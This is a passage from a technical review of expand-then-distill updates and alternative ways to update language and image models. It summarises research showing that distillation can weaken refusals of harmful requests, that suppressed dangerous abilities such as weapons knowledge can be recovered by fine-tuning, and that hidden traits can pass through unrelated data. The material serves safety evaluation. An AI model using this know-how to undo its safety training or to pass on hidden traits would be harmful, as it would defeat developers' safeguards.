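| Uncompressed | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit integers only | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |

Hooker and colleagues used a 5% significance threshold, so about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance. The counts for 30% pruning and 16-bit numbers are barely above that. The effect is clear at 70% pruning, where overall accuracy fell by only 1.7 points but accuracy on 372 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. Some classes gained, but the average loss was far larger than the average gain, so the damage was concentrated in fewer classes.

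The affected images, which made up about a tenth of the test set at 90% pruning, were difficult even for uncompressed networks. These networks classified only 40% of a sample of affected images correctly, compared with 77% of all images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 affected and unaffected images. Of the affected images, 59% showed several objects, compared with 40% of the unaffected ones, and 44% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9%. But 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the unaffected ones, so some of the changed answers may have been no worse than the original answers.

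Pruned networks were also less robust to blur, noise and fog, and to unusual photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers. Removing more weights made these weaknesses worse. Pruning might therefore reduce accuracy more for a user with a poor camera than it does on the standard test.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to distillation. Hooker and colleagues trained their networks on the complete data with correct labels. A student that learns old classes from a small replay memory may see no examples of the unusual cases, so it could lose more accuracy on them.

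### Students that do not match their teachers

If a student reproduced its teacher exactly, there would be no flips between them. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured agreement, which is how often the student and teacher choose the same class. They tested distillation alone, mostly with students the same size as a single teacher network, so a perfect copy was possible in principle.

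A very small network trained on handwritten digits reached over 99% agreement with its teacher. On CIFAR-100, a larger network agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on fewer than 80% of test images, even when distilled with 50,000 extra artificial images. With five networks together as the teacher, the best student reached 86% agreement. Much of that agreement arises because both models are often right. Students of a completely different teacher agreed with the original teacher nearly as often.

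Unsuitable distillation data could not fully explain the failure, because students often failed to match their teachers even on the training images. In a simplified test where the student and teacher had the same architecture, their agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000. The teacher's own weights would have given the student 100% agreement, but training did not find those weights or equivalent ones.

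Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights $\theta_t$ and random weights $\theta_r$:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \lambda\,\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_r .$$

The student still ended up far from the teacher when $\lambda$ was 0.25 or less, but their agreement rose to nearly 100% when $\lambda$ was 0.375 or more. Agreement on test images was 77% whether or not the student started from the teacher's initial random weights.

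The usual student in an expand-then-distill cycle starts between these two cases. It begins as the model in use, which the developer also expanded to create the teacher. If the developer froze the old weights during expansion, many of the student's weights already match the teacher's. But the student lacks the added parameters, and nobody appears to have tested whether it starts close enough to the teacher.

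*On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) reports that small image classifiers differed most from their largest teachers, and attributes this to the students' limited capacity. This is compatible with Stanton and colleagues' result, which shows that training can fail even when the student has enough capacity.

A student that agrees more closely with its teacher is not always better. Some of Stanton and colleagues' students were more accurate than their same-size teachers, which an exact copy could not be. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) argues from theory that a student can move closer to its teacher without improving at the task.

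### In-context learning and perplexity

For language models, the usual average score is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. *Budgeted LoRA* (Sabry and Belz, 2026) found that models with nearly the same perplexity can differ in how well they learn from examples in the prompt (in-context learning).

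They took six layers of a 12-layer model with 130 million parameters and distilled larger teachers into them. This tested compression only. One method froze the original weights and trained low-rank updates. Their own method also gradually reduced the influence of the frozen weights, so that the low-rank part had to take over. In simplified form, each layer computes

$$y = d\,Wx + BAx ,$$

where $W$ is the frozen matrix, $B$ and $A$ are the thin ones, and $d$ starts at 1. A budget sets how much of the computation with $W$ remains at the end. After training, the procedure deletes a frozen matrix if its $d$ is close to zero, approximates it with thin matrices if $d$ is small, and otherwise keeps it.

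The in-context test had 19 simple tasks, such as changing capitalisation or picking an item from a list. The model saw ten examples and had to infer the rule. These are the results with a teacher of 1 billion parameters:

| | Perplexity (lower is better) | In-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary low-rank distillation | 26.50 | 2.7% |
| Budget of 40% | 26.58 | 5.6% |
| Budget of 0% | 28.86 | 5.0% |

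The model with the 40% budget matched ordinary low-rank distillation on perplexity and doubled its in-context accuracy. Even the model with clearly worse perplexity had higher in-context accuracy. But all the accuracies are very low, and Sabry and Belz interpret them only as relative differences. Training all of the student's weights gave better results on both measures, with a perplexity of 17.86. The experiment is good evidence that compressed models can differ in ways perplexity doesn't show, but weak evidence about how much in-context ability a useful model would lose.

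### Refusals and calibration

An update can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, even if the new data are harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used about 15,000 ordinary instructions to distill larger chat models into small ones that had already learned to refuse such requests. This resembles the compression step of a cycle because the students were already working models, but their teachers were separate models rather than expanded versions of them.

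The experiment compared two formats for the training text. The chat format includes the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, and the plain format leaves them out. All tests used the chat format. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is safer.

| Student and test | Before distillation | After, plain format | After, chat format |
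|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

Distillation in the chat format made every model less safe on both tests but raised its score for following ordinary instructions. Llama's instruction-following score rose from 19.8 to 29.0, so a developer who measured only usefulness would have missed the loss of safety.

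Fine-tuning on the same instructions without a teacher can cause the same kind of harm. It raised Gemma's SORRY-Bench figure to 53.2%, slightly more than distillation did. For Llama on HarmBench, however, the figure was 22.5% after fine-tuning and 39.8% after distillation.

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main cause, but their results only partly support this. When the student used the chat format and the teacher the plain one, the Gemma figure was 18.3%, close to its starting value. It reached 51.4% only when both used the chat format. The combination of the two formats seems to matter more than the student's format alone.

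Adding refusals to the distillation data may not keep a compressed model safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes students that became easier to manipulate into harmful answers after learning from refusals written by OpenAI's o1-mini. The teacher gave harmful answers in only 3.1% of the tests. The paper suggests that distillation may have magnified the teacher's small weaknesses or made the students forget their earlier safety training. This study, too, tested distillation alone.

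There is less evidence about calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A common measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. For example, a model might be 90% confident in 60 answers and get 48 (80%) right, and be 60% confident in another 40 and get 24 (60%) right. Its calibration error is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$ percentage points. When Stanton and colleagues distilled groups of image classifiers, the student that agreed most with its teacher was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate. A compressed model that agrees poorly with its teacher could therefore have the right accuracy but misleading confidence. Similar measurements on current language models would be valuable, because an application may use confidence to decide when to ask a person.

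### Abilities the teacher no longer shows

A student learns from what its teacher does, so it may not acquire abilities that the teacher has but does not use. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied this as a way to remove dangerous abilities. Ordinary training can make a model stop showing an ability, but a little fine-tuning often brings it back. They distilled models into students of the same size, without any expansion.

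In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and an otherwise identical model on English alone. They then distilled the English-only model into two students, one starting from random weights and the other from the bilingual model. Both students learned to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly. But when they then trained both students on Korean, the one that had started from the bilingual model learned it much faster, because its weights still contained knowledge of Korean that no longer showed in its outputs.

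They next suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with three standard methods and distilled each resulting model into a randomly initialized student. These students relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers. The same held for models meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, although one suppression method worked less well there.

Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old weights only partly:

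$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta\,\epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its size. A larger $\alpha$ made the ability harder to recover but required more distillation. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as retraining on filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the computing. With an existing 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it made knowledge related to weapons harder to recover but lowered the score on general academic questions by 4.9%. Lee and colleagues think that the distillation there was too short.

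This creates a conflict for an expand-then-distill cycle. Starting the student from the weights of the model in use helps it keep old abilities, and Garcia-Castañeda and colleagues' image classifiers were far less accurate without a good starting point. But those weights may preserve dangerous abilities that earlier training had only suppressed. Starting from random weights would remove more of these dangerous abilities, but it could also remove useful knowledge that the teacher doesn't show during distillation. Palit and colleagues' language models temporarily stopped producing some facts and later recovered them. A new student trained on their outputs before the recovery might never have learned those facts.

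### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also transfer something the developer did not intend to teach, which researchers call subliminal learning. In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher model with a preference for a certain animal generated sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers developed the same preference, although the text contained no references to animals.

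Cloud and colleagues explained it by the starting weights that teacher and student share. A simplified version of the argument assumes small changes. Suppose both networks start from the same weights, and the teacher's training then changes its weights by a small amount $\delta$. For any input, the two networks' outputs differ by about $J\delta$, where $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each weight. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by $\eta J^{\top}\!J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The part of this movement in the teacher's direction is proportional to

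$$\delta^{\top}J^{\top}\!J\,\delta = \lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the networks start from different weights, they respond differently to the same changes and the argument fails.

But a shared start is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with many pairs of small language models and compared each student with control students whose teachers lacked the preference. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control and the typical rise in those cases.

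| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer was much stronger between copies of the same model. A cycle is similar, because the expanded model and the student both start from the model in use. If the new data gave the expanded model an unwanted trait, distillation on unrelated text might pass it on to the student. None of these experiments included expansion, so the effect of the added parameters is unknown.

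Filtering the text may not stop a teacher's preference for an animal from passing to the student. Tang and colleagues tested on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text. They screened out words related to the animal, but the student still acquired the preference. A few hundred different texts, each used repeatedly, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. Removing animal names from the distillation loss greatly reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it when the teacher and student were the same model.

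Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it appeared with low-rank updates of certain sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt: one student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with an empty one, compared with 9% without training. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found the effect only with low-rank training. They attribute it mainly to the student learning a single direction in its internal activity that shifts its behaviour towards the trait. Tang and colleagues observed transfer after training all the weights, but in a model with 160 million parameters, whereas the models in the other two studies had 4 billion or more.

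The student may not acquire exactly the same trait as the teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes groups of related traits within which a teacher with one trait can pass on another. Testing the student only for the teacher's trait could therefore miss a related one.

### Checks before release

These findings suggest testing the model in use, the expanded model and the compressed model on the same questions. Suppose the model in use answers 1,000 of them correctly, and the other two do as follows:

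| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded model right | 930 | 40 |
| Expanded model wrong | 10 | 20 |

The update causes 60 negative flips. The expanded model already gets 20 of them wrong, so better protection during expansion might help with those. The other 40 appear during compression, so the developer should examine the distillation. Distilling a second student from the same teacher would show how many of the 40 recur and how many vary by chance.

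A developer can set a limit on negative flips and reject any update that exceeds it. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that builds such a limit into training, and uses one itself when teaching a model to decline unanswerable questions. A single limit for all questions would not be enough, because a flip on a medical question can do more harm than one on a question about a film title. Developers need to count flips separately for rare classes, less common languages and poor-quality images.

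Small groups also need enough test cases. If a test finds no flips among $n$ independent cases, the true rate could be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. This limit is 1% for 300 cases. For 20 cases, the exact limit is 14%, so finding no flips in so small a sample of a rare class is weak evidence that its flip rate is low.

Perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy are not substitutes for separate tests of abilities such as learning from examples in the prompt. Refusals need testing after every update, even one with harmless data, and in the exact format that users' messages will have. The tests should also vary the system prompt, because Nief and colleagues' results suggest that an unwanted trait may appear with one prompt and not another. To look for such traits, the developer can distil a control student from a teacher that did not train on the new data, then compare the two students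 on the suspected trait and related ones.

Refusal tests are not enough if people can obtain the weights, which may be possible when a model is stored on a phone. The developer should also fine-tune copies of the compressed model on the dangerous ability, at several learning rates, and measure how quickly the most successful attempt recovers it. Lee and colleagues judged their models by this worst case.

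Every release also needs a comparison with the first version, not only the previous one. If the limit is 1% negative flips per round and different questions flip each time, then after ten rounds the model could fail on 10% of the questions that the first version answered correctly, even though every update met the limit.

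## Comparison with other ways of updating a model

A developer whose compressed model fails the release checks can improve the distillation or update the model another way. Several other methods also keep the model at its original size, and many of them need less training.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison gives every method the same final size, training compute, peak memory during training and access to old data. A difference in any of these can decide which method does best. In one test on image classifiers, for example, storing more old images was enough for FOSTER to overtake DER.

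Compute is the easiest of the four to overlook. By a common rule of thumb, running a network takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about 6. A developer might, for example, widen a model with 1 billion parameters by 60%, as Adila and colleagues did, and use 10 billion tokens in each stage.

| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the original model directly | 6 × 1 billion × 10 billion | 6.0 × 10¹⁹ |
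| Training the expanded model | 6 × 1.6 billion × 10 billion | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Running the teacher during distillation | 2 × 1.6 billion × 10 billion | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Training the student | 6 × 1 billion × 10 billion | 6.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Whole cycle (last three steps) | | 18.8 × 10¹⁹ |

The cycle takes 3.1 times as much compute as direct fine-tuning. Freezing the old weights during expansion saves 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, because training doesn't have to calculate changes to them, and lowers the ratio to 2.8. On-policy distillation without freezing adds about as many operations, because the student has to generate the text first, and raises the ratio from 3.1 to 3.5. Training the same model from scratch on 11.2 trillion tokens, as many as Hugging Face used for SmolLM3, would take 1,120 times as much compute as direct fine-tuning.

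Peak memory rises less. In a common set-up, each trained parameter takes about 16 bytes, for the weight, its gradient and the running averages that guide training, and each frozen parameter takes 2. Not counting the network's intermediate values, direct fine-tuning then needs 16 gigabytes, and training all of the expanded model needs 25.6. If the old weights are frozen, expansion needs only 11.6 gigabytes, and memory peaks at 19.2 gigabytes during distillation, when both the student and the frozen teacher are in memory.

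A cycle of expansion and distillation should be compared with direct fine-tuning on the same training budget, which is about three times the usual budget for fine-tuning. Ding and colleagues' code model outperformed direct fine-tuning in a comparison of this kind.

### Direct comparisons on image classifiers

*Pushing the Limits of Distillation-Based Continual Learning via Classifier-Proximal Lightweight Plugins* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared FOSTER with more methods under an equal-storage rule like Zhou and colleagues'. Each method had 23.5 megabytes in total for its final network and stored images. The classifiers learned CIFAR-100 in ten rounds.

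| | Parameters | Stored images | Average accuracy | Last accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 0.46 million | 7,431 | 70.7% | 58.1% |
| WA | 0.46 million | 7,431 | 69.3% | 59.0% |
| BiC | 0.46 million | 7,431 | 70.3% | 59.2% |
| FOSTER | 0.46 million | 7,431 | 72.2% | 59.3% |
| DER | 4.60 million | 2,000 | 71.2% | 60.3% |
| TagFex | 5.62 million | 700 | 74.0% | 64.1% |
| WA with plug-ins | 0.54 million | 7,327 | 75.0% | 64.8% |

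iCaRL, WA and BiC never expand the network and use distillation only to prevent forgetting. WA also rescales the weights for new classes, as FECIL does, and BiC corrects the same bias in another way.

After the last round, FOSTER's accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points above WA's and 0.1 above BiC's. All the methods ran with the same single random seed, so these differences mean little. FOSTER's average accuracy across rounds was clearly higher, so the temporary second backbone seems to have helped in earlier rounds and lost its advantage by the last. Accuracy lost with each compression would produce this pattern if it accumulated, but the experiment doesn't test for that. The storage budget doesn't count the second backbone that FOSTER needs during training.

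The most accurate method makes the network slightly larger in each round. Xu and colleagues first train the backbone as WA does, then freeze it and train a small low-rank module, called a plug-in, attached to its last layer. The plug-in stays frozen in later rounds, and the classification layer uses the features from all the plug-ins. After ten rounds, the network was 17% larger than FOSTER's and 5.5 points more accurate. Xu and colleagues ran each older method with both its recommended training time and the longer time that the plug-ins require, and used the better score, so shorter training does not explain the older methods' lower accuracy.

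The benefit of the plug-ins varied a lot between tests. When every method stored 2,000 images, the plug-ins raised WA's accuracy after the last round by 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 with ten rounds, 0.3 points with twenty rounds, and 7.9 points on ImageNet-100. Placing plug-ins in the first or middle layers made the classifier worse, probably because a change there affects all the later layers.

For language models there are no direct comparisons to report, so the other methods can only be judged by their own results.

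### Continued pretraining with replay

The simplest alternative is to continue the original training on new text mixed with some old text, which is called replay. Pretraining usually ends with a very low learning rate, at which a model learns little, so the developer raises the rate and then lowers it again, which is called re-warming. The higher rate also makes the model forget more, and replay is meant to prevent this. Hou and colleagues describe work by Ibrahim and colleagues that combined re-warming with a small amount of replay. Models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters learned the new text while performing almost as well as before on the old text.

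If a share $\alpha$ of each training batch is old text, the compute per new token rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha} .$$

Training takes 1.33 times as much compute when 25% of the training data is replayed as it does with no replay, and twice as much when 50% is replayed. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) tested both rates on models with 99 million to 6 billion parameters. The models learned English, French and German in turn, with 100 billion tokens of each.

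Without replay, the 560-million-parameter model finished with a loss of about 3.3 nats per token across the three languages. With 50% replay, its loss was about 3.0, so the typical probability of each correct token was about 35% higher. A 1-billion-parameter model trained without replay had a similar loss and took about as much compute per new token as the smaller model with replay. The smaller model would be the better choice for a phone because it needs little more than half the memory.

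More replay brought diminishing returns. Across all the model sizes, 25% replay was a better use of compute than a larger model, but going from 25% to 50% was not. A developer who spent the whole budget of an expand-then-distill cycle on replay instead could raise the replay share to 68%, but the last part of that increase might do little good. Temporary parameters could be a better use of that part of the budget, though nobody appears to have tested this.

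The same experiments included a nearly free improvement. Every 500 batches, the training procedure moved the weights back most of the way to where they had been 500 batches earlier, keeping only a tenth of the change:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + 0.1\,(\theta_{\text{trained}} - \theta_{\text{old}}) .$$

This favours changes that help on many batches over those that help on only a few. With 25% replay, it raised the 560-million-parameter model's average on three standard tests from 66.4% to 67.5%, about the same as joint training on all three languages (67.3%). The 6-billion-parameter model reached 76.8%, compared with 72.6% for joint training, a result the paper calls unexpected. The 1-billion-parameter model gained little.

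The main weakness of replay is that it needs old data. These experiments kept all the earlier text on disk, so they don't show how well a small replay memory would work. A developer who builds on another company's model usually has none of its training text.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

A low-rank update needs no old data, takes less memory to train and can be merged into the original weights, so the model stays the same size. It can change the weights in only a few directions, which limits forgetting but may also limit how much the model learns.

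In *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, Owodunni and Kumar (2025) added Galician, Swahili or Urdu to an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They used about 1.2 billion tokens of the new language and no text in the old ones. Their method, LayRA, trains the input embedding and output layers, and applies low-rank updates to only the first ten and last two of the layers between them. Earlier research suggested that a multilingual model's first layers process the input in its own language, the middle layers work mostly in English, and the last layers translate back, so a new language should need few changes to the middle layers.

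The table shows accuracy after adding Swahili, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Each question has three possible answers, so random guessing gives 33%.

| | English | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 54.9% | 51.3% | 49.0% | 39.2% |
| Training all weights | 52.9% | 44.4% | 34.2% | 45.5% |
| Low-rank updates in every layer | 55.9% | 48.8% | 45.3% | 47.7% |
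| LayRA | 54.2% | 47.4% | 46.8% | 45.3% |

After training all its weights, the model did little better than guessing in Hindi. Both low-rank methods avoided most of that loss, and the difference between them was small. LayRA kept more Hindi but less English and Spanish. Owodunni and Kumar found that, across all their tests, LayRA preserved the old languages best and learned the new ones least. Urdu was the hardest of the three new languages to add to Llama, probably because the model splits Urdu script into too many small pieces.

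Low-rank updates can still fail badly when there are many of them. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, taught a 7-billion-parameter model 100 short passages one after another and merged a low-rank update into the weights after each. They asked the model questions about each passage just after it had learned it, and again after all 100.

| | Just after learning | At the end |
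|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary low-rank updates | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |
| Layers chosen by the model | 35.4% | 20.5% |

The model could answer 28% of the questions before any of this training, and even with the best method it answered fewer after 100 updates. Training the model to choose which of its layers to update helped it learn each passage, but it retained little more than it did with a fixed rule. A hundred separate updates on single passages are a harsh test, and a developer could avoid much of the damage by collecting the passages and training on them together. But that approach scored 26.5%, which is still below the model's original score. Wang, Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on statements didn't prepare the model to answer questions.

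The best choice of layers to train appears to depend on the material, as Adila and colleagues also found. Training the last layers worked best for learning facts from short passages, while learning a new language also required training the first layers.

### Updating a few memory slots

Low-rank updates change how the network processes every token. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) instead changes only a few parameters for each new fact. It replaces one feed-forward layer of a language model with a memory layer, a table of 1 million trainable slots. For each token, the layer looks up the few slots that match best and combines their contents.

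Training every slot that a new fact activates would still cause forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The method therefore scores slots by how specific they are to the new text. If a slot receives $c$ of the $C$ lookups in a batch, and was active in $b$ of $B$ batches of ordinary text, its score is

$$\frac{c}{C}\,\log\frac{B+1}{b+1} .$$

Suppose two slots each receive 4% of the lookups. The one active in 10 of 1,000 batches of ordinary text scores 0.18, and the one active in 900 scores 0.004. Training changes only the highest-scoring slots, 500 out of the million in the main experiment.

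After the models had learned 1,000 facts, Lin and colleagues tested them on other general-knowledge questions. The score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, by 71% with low-rank updates and by 11% with sparse memory updates, although the memory model had learned the new facts at least as well as the others.

The models in this comparison differ in size. The table contains about 1 billion numbers, while the layer it replaced had 50 million parameters and the whole original model had 1.3 billion. Each token uses only a tiny part of the table, so the model stays fast, but a phone running it would have to store the whole table.

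The developer also has to include the memory layer from the start or add it to a finished model. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried the second option with a 500-million-parameter model. They replaced three trained feed-forward layers with empty memory layers, which immediately damaged the model, and then trained the new layers on thousands of general instructions to repair it. After this, the model learned new facts through sparse updates with less forgetting than through full fine-tuning. But the repair stage is itself a risky update, and they tested only one small model.

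### Self-distillation without expansion

A model can also act as its own teacher. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the fact that a language model performs better with a worked example in its prompt. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 42% of the problems without an example and all of them with a suitable one. The teacher is the model with the example, and the student is the same model without it, which learns by on-policy distillation.

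Matching the teacher also requires a smaller change to the model than matching a set of expert answers. The teacher's outputs differed from the original model's by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the expert answers. When Shenfeld and colleagues used distillation to teach one model three skills in sequence, it kept the earlier skills while learning the later ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training moved on to the next.

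They also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. The indirect questions in the last column, such as which countries had needed international aid, required combining facts.

| | Every detail correct | Correct but possibly incomplete | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 37% | 7% |
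| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| Right article in the prompt, no training | 91% | 100% | 100% |

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as many operations as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long, because the student model has to generate answers during training. It therefore saves little computation or time compared with an expand-then-distill cycle. Self-distillation also depends on how well the model learns from examples. On science questions, it beat fine-tuning by 7 points with a 14-billion-parameter model and by 4 points with a 7-billion-parameter one, but did worse than fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter one. It may therefore be a poor choice for models that run on phones, which most need to stay small.

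In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found much more forgetting with SDPO, a related form of self-distillation in which the teacher sees feedback or a solution. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn, and compared SDPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards whole answers. SDPO learned faster at first and raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 33% to 56%, compared with 45% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's mathematics accuracy had fallen back to 34%, and its tool-use score had dropped to 10%, compared with 49% for the original model. A version whose teacher followed the student more closely collapsed completely after the third stage. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

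One proposed explanation for the forgetting is that a teacher with extra information can change the student more than the task requires. Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly, 25% in a short style and 25% in a long one. The smallest change that raises its accuracy to 80% brings each style to 40% and moves the model 0.19 nats from its starting point. A teacher that has seen a short solution might instead move the model to 70% short and 10% long. The accuracy is the same, but the distance is 0.45 nats, and larger movements tend to cause more forgetting.

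The two studies used different teachers and tasks, so these results don't directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, but they do show that having the student write the text is not enough to prevent forgetting. *iSDFT* (2026), which proposes another variant, draws the same conclusion. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) notes that earlier theory leaves unclear how the teacher's hints affect what the student learns.

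Shenfeld and colleagues found that a student trained on text the teacher had written in advance did better than a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning, but worse than a student trained on text it wrote itself, which is called on-policy distillation. This may be the most useful finding for an expand-then-distill cycle, because a compressed language model might benefit from on-policy distillation in the same way.

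### Model merging

Wang, Zhao and colleagues recovered some of the lost abilities by averaging the weights from before and after training. Mathematics training had lowered accuracy on a set of logic puzzles from 81.6% to 74.5%, and averaging raised it to 76.4%. Keeping only the 16 strongest directions of each weight change raised it to 79.4%, but lost 6 points of the improvement in competition mathematics. Editing the weights in these ways takes almost no compute and needs no data, so a developer could try it after any update, including a cycle of expansion and distillation whose student starts from the model in use.

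Merging can also combine separate updates. If two copies of a model with weights $\theta_0$ learn different material and change by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, their average is

$$\theta_0 + \tfrac12\Delta_1 + \tfrac12\Delta_2 .$$

While the copies train, neither can overwrite what the other learns. But averaging them halves each copy's changes, and averaging ten copies would leave only a tenth of each. Owodunni and Kumar saw this weakening on a task of choosing the right ending for a story. Training on Galician and Swahili together raised Swahili accuracy from 55.9% to 62.1%, while averaging two models that had each learned one of the languages raised it to only 56.5%. On the sentence test described earlier, however, the merged model did almost as well in Swahili as joint training, at 43.6% against 43.7%.

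Merging models works only if they have the same shape and similar weights, so a developer would usually have to distil an expanded model before merging it with the original.

### Pruning and reusing weights

Most trained networks work nearly as well without some of their weights, so those weights can be reused to learn new data. Mallya and Lazebnik introduced this approach in 2018 as PackNet. After each task, PackNet removes the least important weights, briefly retrains the rest and freezes them. It then uses the removed weights to learn the next task. The network never grows, and later training cannot change the weights that earlier tasks rely on.

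The free space runs out quickly, though. If each task keeps half of the weights still free, the first task gets 50% of the network, the second 25% and the fifth about 3%. The system also needs a task label for each input so that it can switch off the weights trained for later tasks. The method therefore suits a robot with a few distinct jobs better than a general assistant.

*Compacting, Picking and Growing*, a 2019 method by Hung and colleagues, relaxes both limits on capacity. For a new task, it learns which frozen weights to reuse and enlarges the network if accuracy is still below a target, so the network's size is no longer fixed. Both methods remove weights before new learning begins, while an expand-then-distill cycle adds weights first and compresses later. Pruning first avoids a larger training run, but it removes some of the weights that support old abilities before it is known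 how much capacity the new material needs.

### Keeping the added modules

A developer who can accept some growth doesn't have to compress the model. How fast it grows depends on the kind of module added: it doubles in size after one update if each update adds a second copy of the original network, but after a hundred if each adds low-rank modules 1% the size of that network. In their survey of continual learning for language models, Chen and colleagues rate methods of this kind as needing little compute to train and causing almost no forgetting, but requiring more and more storage and answering slightly more slowly.

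The harder problem is deciding which module to use. The frozen modules don't change, but if the wrong one is chosen, it looks to the user as if the model has forgotten. Xu and colleagues avoid the choice by running all their plug-ins on every image and training a small unit to weight the results. The unit learns to give less weight to older plug-ins, which can add noise because they were not trained on images from later rounds. Google's sleep framework uses a router to choose the module.

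### Retrieval

A retrieval system stores new documents outside the model, searches them when a user asks a question and puts the best matches into the prompt. The model's weights don't change, so it forgets nothing, and the developer can correct or delete a document at any time. The 200,000 tokens of disaster articles would take up about a megabyte, so even a phone could store them.

In Shenfeld and colleagues' test, models given the right article in the prompt answered 91% of questions fully correctly, the best result of any method. But the test always supplied the right article, and a real search sometimes fails to find it. The untrained model answered none of the questions without the article, so the search would have to succeed about 98% of the time to match self-distillation (89%), and 88% of the time to match ordinary fine-tuning (80%).

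A model may also make poor use of a long text in its prompt. Wang, Gupta and colleagues asked a model questions about documents of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. It scored 29.5% without the document, 35.5% with all of it in the prompt, and 41.5% after a low-rank update trained on it. They used only 20 documents, so the figures are rough. Retrieval is also much better suited to facts than to skills such as fluency in Swahili, which a model won't gain from a few Swahili documents in its prompt.

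### What laboratories have documented

OpenAI's 2019 report on OpenAI Five, a system that played the computer game Dota 2, describes the expansion step of the cycle. Over ten months of training, OpenAI repeatedly enlarged and altered the network without changing its behaviour, using techniques based on Net2Net. It called this "surgery" and used it to avoid restarting training whenever the design or the game changed. The network did not return to its earlier size.

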